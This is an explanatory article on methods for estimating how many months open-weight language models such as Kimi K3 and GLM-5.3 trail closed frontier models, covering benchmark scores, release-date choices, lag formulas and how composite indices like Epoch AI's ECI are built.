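# Estimating How Many Months an Open-Weight Model Trails the Frontier: Pretraining Tests and Benchmark Comparisons

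## What is being compared: open and closed models, pretraining and post-training

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

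The frontier is the best closed models at a given date. Open-weight models have usually reached the same level of performance later, and the lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimating the lag of a new open-weight model requires deciding which earlier closed model it equals, on what measure, and as of what date. Careful observers came to quite different conclusions about Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

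### Open-weight and closed models

The weights hold much of what a model has learned. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to numerical dials that training sets. A user of GPT or Claude can talk to the model through an app but never possesses it, whereas an open-weight release lets the user run the model privately and alter it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that "open source", unlike "open weight", also requires enough code and information for outsiders to study how the system was made. Moonshot and its rivals can post weights and say little about their training data, so outsiders have to judge the training largely from tests.

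Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, but the division between open and closed models does not exactly follow national borders. The research group Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max as available only through an API, which lets other software use a model running on the developer's servers. Epoch AI's table also includes open-weight models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b) and Google DeepMind (Gemma 4 31B), though both companies keep their best models closed.

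Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it takes a lot of hardware. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more specialised chips, so most people use a model of this size through a hosting company. This still differs from using a closed model, because any company may become a host. Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would let Moonshot draw on hardware that other firms had already paid for.

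The estimated lag depends on whether the "frontier" includes unreleased models. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models in house. Comparing public release dates leaves those months before release out of the lag.

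### Who uses lag estimates, and why

Buyers want to know what they give up by choosing the cheaper or more controllable model. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that in June 2026 nearly all hosts of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, and Anthropic's recent Claude Opus models cost $5 and $25. A company that was satisfied with the closed models of some months earlier might choose GLM-5.2 for its lower price.

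A buyer should also check the price per task, since GLM-5.2 generated more tokens per task than other leading open-weight models. Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) points out that Moonshot's successor to K3, which went on sale in October, cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Some buyers choose open-weight models for reasons other than price. Interconnects describes AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because they could run it fast on their own machines and no developer could change it while they were using it.

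Forecasters use the lag to estimate how capabilities spread. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page collecting its work on the subject, lists tracking how quickly frontier capabilities become widely accessible as one purpose. A forecaster who knows when closed models first managed a task and how long open-weight models usually take to follow can roughly estimate when anyone will have access to a model that can do it.

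That date gives governments advance notice of when a capability will be available without its developer's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can decide who gets access to which version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Nobody can enforce such an arrangement once other people have the weights on their own computers. Z.ai screens requests on its own platform, but that screening doesn't apply when someone runs its model elsewhere.

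Developers of open-weight models can still act before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A government that first sees such a skill in a closed model can use the lag to judge how long it has to get software patched.

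### Pretraining, post-training and chain of thought

Developers train a model in stages, and a simple question shows what each contributes. How old was Mary Shelley when *Frankenstein* first appeared? She was born on 30 August 1797 and the book came out on 1 January 1818, so she was 20.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The computer processes trillions of tokens of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts each next token better. Both of Shelley's dates appear often in biographies and encyclopaedias, and a model that predicts such text well ends up storing them. A freshly pretrained model, called a base model, is not yet an assistant. Given the bare question, it may continue with another quiz question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

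Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program or a judge rewards successful attempts. After post-training, the model answers the question about Shelley. With enough of this training, it can also look up a missing date or go back to correct a mistake.

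Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Here it might write down the two years, subtract to get 21, then note that January comes before August and correct the result to 20. If the model must answer without writing out its reasoning, it has to recall both dates and make the correction inside the network before it produces a word, and it may well answer 21. Evaluators call this a no-CoT test, and some use it to measure more directly what the model learned in pretraining.

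In practice, the stages are less distinct. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai built the model from which GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 descend. Z.ai first trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens, favouring code and reasoning from early on. A "mid-training" phase then raised the amount of text the model could take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000, with an emphasis on long records of agents at work. Post-training followed, with fine-tuning and a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages. The model therefore had some practice for agent tasks before post-training began, and a test of "pretraining" reflects part of that practice.

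### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Most scores are percentages. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 correctly answered 93.5% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, and Claude Fable 5 92.6%. Other scores only have meaning relative to other models. GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work, uses Elo points, a system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses against each other. Moonshot reported 1668 points for K3 and 1760 for Fable 5, a gap that corresponds to Fable 5 winning about 63% of direct comparisons on the standard Elo scale. An analyst needs dated scores from earlier models to convert either kind of score into months.

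Test conditions also affect the result. One condition is the harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, K3 scored almost the same with Moonshot's own harness (67.5) as with a standard one (67.3). The time limit can matter much more. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model completed 105 of 869 hacking tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit.

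A score listed under one model's name can include another model's work. Some of Moonshot's scores for "Claude Fable 5" include tasks where Fable 5 refused a request and the harness passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Developers also publish different scores for the same model on the same test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works by typing commands, Moonshot gives GLM-5.2 a score of 82.7 and Z.ai gives it 81.0. A difference of a point or two between rival models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

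Equal score gaps can reflect unequal differences in ability. Z.ai reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores between 88.0 and 88.8 for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test hardly separates them. GLM-5.3 scored 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on that test, but 23.7 points higher on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, where the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

### Close to the frontier in one stage, further behind in the other

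GLM-5.3 is also the clearest example of how much post-training alone can change a score. Z.ai says it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Its score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE and from 19.4 to 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, was smaller, from 54.7 to 62.5, although the model could use tools. Over the two months between the announcements, a test that perfectly isolated pretraining would have shown no progress, while a coding benchmark would have shown the model getting closer to the frontier.

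The two stages need different resources. A better base model generally takes more computing power and more data, and Chan told Krywko that American export controls on advanced chips, in force since 2022, have constrained Chinese developers' computing capacity. Post-training also takes substantial resources, but a developer can repeat it on an existing base model. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, such as by running tests on code. It is much less effective at teaching obscure facts that the base model never stored. A developer short of chips can therefore come close to the frontier in programming even if its base model resembles a considerably older one.

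A model can also be stronger in pretraining than in post-training. In what it admits is "a broad oversimplification", Interconnects credits Z.ai with a particular strength in post-training and calls Kimi "more of a pretraining masterpiece". Consistent with that description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training. It reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks. This modest gain on an in-house test cannot establish how much capability from pretraining the first version of K3 had left unused.

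### The reference models and their dates

The table below lists models that recur in estimates of the lag. For open-weight models, it gives the date of first announcement or sale separately from the date the weights became available.

| Model | Developer | Announced or first available | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | Closed |
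| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | Closed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, selected partners only | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Closed |
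| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026, subscribers only | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | Late August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Closed |

Epoch AI's table supplies most of the dates up to June 2026. It gives only one date each for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so we use that date in both columns. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirms the release date of K3's weights, and Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) confirms the date GLM-5.3 was announced. The exact day for Fable 5.1 comes from iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), since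 Anthropic's page gives only the month. Moonshot promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November.

Sources sometimes give different dates for the same model. Krywko says K3 was unveiled on 17 July, a day later than Moonshot's date, and Interconnects dates GLM-5.2 to 22 June, six days after its weights became public according to Willison and Epoch AI. Dates in model identifiers can also mislead. The identifier for Claude Opus 4.5 contains the date 1 November 2025, more than three weeks before Anthropic released the model.

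For the open-weight models, using the announcement date instead of the date the weights were released makes a difference of about two weeks at most. The choice of release date matters more for Claude Mythos. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI* (Torres, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the first Mythos only to cybersecurity professionals and selected business partners in April, and that the public first got a model of that class in June, with Fable 5. An evaluator who counts restricted releases as part of the frontier therefore measures the lag from a date up to two months earlier than one who counts only public releases.

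## How a score is turned into a number of months

The usual calculation needs one score and two dates. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model on date D, and the model scores S on some test. An analyst searches the record of closed models for the earliest date, T, on which one of them scored at least S. Then:

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to the Intelligence Index, a composite score published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In mid-June 2026 the best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.2, with 51 points. The first closed model to score that much was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, 103 days later, so the lag was 3.4 months.

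The same data also show the gap in points. The best closed model that June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2. On a graph of the best closed and open-weight scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines at a given score, and the gap in points is the vertical distance at a given date. People prefer months partly because nine points on an index mean little to most readers.

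To calculate the lag, yaroslavvb counts only open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model, which leaves 23 of 324. The rest are excluded because many developers build small models to run cheaply, and the years between a small model and the closed model it matches may not show how far the best open-weight models trail.

### Raschka's day counts

In December 2026 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka made the same calculation in days (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). He used a different index from the same company, the Progress Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted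 back from the day the weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the model was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December, when Raschka published his figures, it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and no better open-weight model had appeared.

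The release-day lag describes how quickly Moonshot matched an earlier closed model. The present-day lag describes the position of someone who must use the best open-weight model available now. It grows by one day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no open-weight model had beaten it before K3.1 Pro, the present-day lag would have climbed to 194 days by 3 November and fallen to 64 the next day. (GLM-5.3 came out in between, so the real peak may have been lower.)

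An average of release-day lags is therefore shorter than the average lag over time. If each record-setting open-weight model arrives 80 days behind and the next one comes 100 days later, the present-day lag grows from 80 to 180 days between releases and averages 130. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so its result isn't directly comparable with Raschka's release-day figures.

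| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Level first reached | Closed model released that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
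| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the matching closed model only for K3.1 Pro and Ergo. For the other three, we subtracted the lag he gives from each model's release date and looked up what came out that day in Epoch AI's model lists. Each date matches a major OpenAI release, which suggests that the day counts are sound.

The lags do not shrink steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the frontier in 2024 than Kimi K3 was two years later. Ergo has the longest lag in the table, but it was not the best open-weight model when Amazon released it, because K3.1 Pro already scored 14 points more. An open-weight model had therefore passed Fable 5's level by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 came out. Ergo's 175-day lag measures how far Amazon trailed. Raschka included Ergo because he also wanted to compare the best American open-weight model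 with the best Chinese one, but it would not count under yaroslavvb's rule.

### Which date counts as the release

Counting an open-weight model from its announcement or first sale, instead of from the release of its weights, shortens the lag. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced 11 days before the weights came out, the lag falls from 95 days to 84. For K3.1 Pro, which Willison tried on its first day of sale, it falls from 64 days to 52. The earlier date suits a customer who is willing to use Moonshot's own service, while the weights' release date matters to a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines and to a government preparing for misuse.

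The closed model's date can also be debatable. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache*, recalls that Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after its release, under a directive from the US government. The formula still uses 9 June, because T is the first day on which a closed model reached the score. That is reasonable for measuring when a company could first offer a model this good, but less so for a buyer comparing the models on sale, who would count from Fable 5's return and get a shorter lag for Ergo.

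Counting restricted releases such as Claude Mythos Preview can also make T earlier. It doesn't change T for K3.1 Pro, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and its restricted version together (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

### Unreleased models and the argument over Kimi K2.6

After Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, two people in an online discussion used much the same facts to reach very different estimates. The first put the gap between American and Chinese models at less than two months, excluding Mythos. K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On the index's component tests, K2.6 led by 54% to 52% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and Opus 4.6 led by 46% to 44% on Terminal-Bench Hard.

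The second person replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. This person argued that this difference alone put the true gap at about six months, assuming a Kimi model would match Mythos on benchmarks by about the end of the year. They also predicted that programmers in a blind trial would strongly prefer Opus 4.6 to K2.6, but gave no measurements.

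The first estimate was slightly too low even by its own method. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April, 74 days later, or nearly two and a half months. Strictly, the formula also requires a closed model that scored at least 54, and Opus 4.6 fell one point short. The lag is longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite score. K2.6 scores 151.6 on it, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. By that measure K2.6 was at least five months behind, without counting any unreleased model.

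Mythos does not change the formula's result for K2.6. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic made the first early version available for internal use on 24 February. Opus 4.6 had been on sale since 5 February, so Anthropic's customers had a model of roughly K2.6's level before its staff had Mythos. To show a longer lag, an analyst would need to know when Anthropic first had Opus 4.6, or an equally good model, in house.

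The second person was answering a different question, which was how long after Anthropic first had Mythos an open-weight model would catch up with it. In April, nobody could calculate that from existing scores, since no open-weight model had caught up. The estimate also conflicts with its own assumption, because 24 February to the end of December is ten months, not six.

Later results give a rough check. Willison (2026) quotes a test in which Anthropic's security researchers gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, six months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos, so an open-weight model had come close to Mythos on this one skill in about the time the second person suggested. On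 the Progress Index, which measures general ability, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November. If Mythos Preview was no stronger than Fable 5 on that index, an open-weight model caught up with it in at most 253 days, or a little over eight months.

Anyone who counts unreleased models should do so on both sides. Moonshot also has each model in house for a while before release. If a closed developer takes c days from finishing a model to releasing it, and an open-weight developer takes d days, then:

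lag between finished models = lag between releases + c − d

Suppose Anthropic held a model for 90 days before release and Moonshot held its equivalent for 14. A lag of 64 days between releases would then be a lag of 140 days between finished models. But companies seldom publish these holding times, c and d. Raschka counts only public models and adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting only public models makes sense for buyers, who can't use unreleased ones, but less sense for people who want to know which country's researchers are ahead.

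### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

On 3 December 2026, the best closed model on Raschka's chart was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released 24 days earlier. It scored 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. No open-weight model had reached 368, so the lag at that level was at least 24 days. This minimum grows by one day each day until an open-weight model reaches that score.

K3.1 Pro's 93 days and its 31-point deficit are therefore compatible. The 93 days measure how much earlier closed models had reached the same level of performance, and the 31 points measure how far they had improved since then. Converting the 31 points into months would require a forecast of how fast open-weight models will improve.

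Open-weight models trail by much more on some individual tests. Amazon (2026) published a comparison on Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark of scientific tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. The best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, scored 35.7%, and Ergo scored 21.3%. No open-weight model in the comparison had reached 50%. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives that model's release date as 22 September, so a closed model had reached 50% by then at the latest. The lag at 50% was therefore at least 70 days when Amazon published its results, and it was still growing.

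Statisticians call a wait censored if it has started but not yet finished. An analyst who averages only the waits for levels that open-weight models have already reached leaves out every unfinished wait, including any that may turn out to be very long, so the average tends to be too short. Reporting each unfinished wait as "at least" so many days avoids part of the problem.

The formula can also fail when open-weight models outscore every closed model in the comparison. On DeepSWE, Amazon's comparison has K3.1 Pro at 77.9% and Ergo at 74.2%, both above Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). None of the closed models listed had reached the open-weight models' scores, so there is no T to subtract. However, Amazon's list leaves out the Fable models, and one of them may have reached those scores first.

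### Missing results and noisy scores

A closed model that nobody tested can't be used to set T, even if it was the first to reach the level. Amazon also tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses, whose data it had kept out of training. Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and 85.3% for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. Amazon published no result for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, which came out between those dates. Based on the tested models, the lag is at least 70 days, counting from Opus 5.5, and could be up to 222 days if a closed model passed 65.4% immediately after GPT-5.5's release. If Fable 5 would have passed 65.4%, the lag is at least 175 days, the same as Ergo's on the Progress Index.

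If closed models are missing from the data, the lag generally looks shorter than it is, because the search for T skips them and stops at a later one. Missing open-weight models have the opposite effect. Epoch AI warned with its October 2025 estimate that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough test results for a score.

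Small differences in score can also change the lag by weeks. On the Intelligence Index, Willison reported 55 points for K3.1 Pro, 53 for Fable 5.1 and 58 for Opus 5.5. Because Fable 5.1 was two points short, the formula uses Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later. This makes K3.1 Pro's lag 43 days, compared with 64 on the Progress Index. Yet Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. The formula measures lag from the release dates of closed models, so the result can shift by the whole gap between two releases even when the models are nearly equal.

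The calendar and index choices together can change the estimate substantially. K3.1 Pro was 31 days behind if counted from its first sale and matched with Opus 5.5, but 93 days behind on Raschka's present-day count. Readers can't tell which count produced either number unless the method is given too.

Scores near the bottom of a scale are especially unreliable. yaroslavvb applied a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to models from several years earlier, which could do very little on its tests. The index ranked Solar Mini, a small open-weight model, above larger models that were clearly stronger when it came out, such as Llama-2-70B, so yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand.

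Epoch AI tries to allow for noise by counting a statistical tie as catching up. Its analysts repeatedly draw random samples of the benchmark results and recalculate every model's ECI score from each sample. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag then runs from the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight model. With this rule, the average lag for January to May 2026 was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

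The tie rule favours open-weight models because it counts a closed model as ahead only when it is clearly better, which is hard to establish from sparse data. For example, Epoch AI gave Llama 3.1 405B 128.1 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, 130.0, and rated the two as level. Llama therefore had no lag until OpenAI's next release in September 2024. Raschka used a stricter rule and put Llama 71 days behind, counting from GPT-4o's release. Epoch AI's own score for GPT-4o (128.4) is also slightly above Llama's, so the two analysts disagree about what counts as catching up rather than about how good Llama was.

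### What a month is worth

The difference in score that corresponds to one month of lag changes over time. In March 2023, GPT-4 had an ECI score of about 126. By June 2024, 15 months later, the best closed model had 130. In August 2025, under 14 months later, GPT-5 had 150. One month of lag therefore corresponded to about a quarter of a point in the first period and about one and a half points in the second.

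Epoch AI intends the ECI scale to be linear, so that a ten-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index launched, a five-point rise roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. By that conversion, a model three months behind at the faster pace can handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can. At the slower pace, the difference would be about 10%.

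A model can therefore be far behind in time and close in points. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, in the spring of 2024. Closed models had improved so little in the meantime that GPT-4o, released that May, was only about three points ahead. Two years later, K2.6 had a much shorter lag but was roughly six points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model on sale. Choosing an open-weight model over a closed one thus meant giving up more points in 2026 than in 2024, though the comparison is approximate because the scores come from two editions of the index.

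When closed models improve at a steady rate, the gap in points is roughly that rate multiplied by the lag in months. If the rate rises from one point a month to two, the gap for a constant four-month lag grows from four points to eight. An open-weight developer that stays the same number of points behind will seem to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, but only because closed models now gain those points faster.

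A forecast that assumes a constant lag therefore requires open-weight models to improve faster as frontier progress accelerates. To match Fable 5.2 with the 64-day lag that K3.1 Pro had on its release day, an open-weight model would have to come out by 12 January 2027, ten weeks after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. It would need to score 31 points more than K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index.

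## Composite indices and the lags they give

To calculate a lag, an analyst needs one score that can rank models released years apart. A single benchmark rarely provides it, because models slightly too weak for a test and models far too weak both score near 0%, and strong models similarly bunch together near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that models improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle range, where a benchmark can separate them.

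A composite index covers a longer period by combining many tests. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis combine them in different ways, and their indices can give very different lags for the same model.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on item response theory, which researchers in education developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks in the index at 41. The method assumes that one number describes each model and two numbers describe each benchmark:

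- C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* links the three with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability, and the curve flattens near 0% and 100%.

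Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two equally difficult benchmarks. WeirdML tests unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. The table gives the expected scores of a model with an ECI of 140 and one with an ECI of 150.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model at 140 | Model at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |

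For the stronger model on ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) is 0.72. The same ten-point difference in capability produces a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

The calculation also works in reverse, estimating a model's capability from its score. A score of 59% on WeirdML and a score of 72% on ARC-AGI both correspond to a capability of about 150, so the index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

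Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results with many missing entries. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other. If the same models score much lower on one test than on another, the first must be harder. A chain of such overlaps can connect a test that suited the models of 2023 to one that suits the models of 2026. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power.

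The formula contains only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

Actual scores scatter around the curve, and Epoch AI estimates this noise separately for each benchmark. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Benchmarks with steep curves give more precise estimates for models whose capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Near the middle of the curve, an error of five percentage points shifts a model's estimated capability by 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but by about one point on ARC-AGI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, those shifts equal about two months of progress for WeirdML and less than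 one month for ARC-AGI.

Combining many benchmarks reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0, with a 90% interval from 150.2 to 154.0. That interval spans more than three months of frontier progress.

### How the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that the company selects. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, introduced in November 2026. This version has nine tests in four categories that count for 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The most heavily weighted tests count for 15% each, and they include AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through long business projects.

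AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, not percentages, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. The company chose those constants and the weights, whereas in the ECI the statistical fit determines each benchmark's influence.

A weighted average counts equal gains on a test equally, whatever the starting score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so a model that gains ten percentage points on it gains one index point, whether it rose from 5% to 15% or from 85% to 95%. A saturated test adds nearly the same amount to every strong model's index score. GPQA Diamond counted for 6% of version 4.1, so a model that scored 93% on it received about 5.6 index points, nearly the same as its rivals.

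Artificial Analysis regularly replaces such tests with harder ones, which lowers the scores. VentureBeat reported that the top models fell from 73 points to 50 or below when version 4.0 came out in January 2026. The company issued nine versions between then and November, and five of them added or removed tests. Smaller revisions can also affect scores, which rose slightly in August after Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of the answers.

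The change from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June shows how much the choice of tests can affect a comparison. The April scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores come from its announcement of version 4.1 (2026).

| Model | Version 4.0, April 2026 | Version 4.1, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 57 | 46 |
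| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 52 | 44 |

The new version of the index gave more weight to agent tasks and used harder versions of several tests. Although the models were the same, GPT-5.5's lead over the better of the two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grew from 6 points to 11. Kimi K2.6 went from 2 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 1 point behind.

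### Epoch AI's estimates of the general lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months. The calculated average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in capability was 7 ECI points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

Alongside its four-month average for early 2026, Epoch AI reported a gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. The four-month lag is longer than the October estimate, but it is only weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind, since it lies well inside the October interval. The averages were also weighted differently, with the October estimate giving equal weight to each capability level that open-weight models had reached and the May estimate giving equal weight to each day.

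Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It had published no newer estimate of the general lag by late November 2026, but its September data show the gap in points after May. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Fable 5 by about 10.5 points in June, and Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to about five in July. No closed model had beaten Fable 5's score by mid-August, when those data end.

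### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

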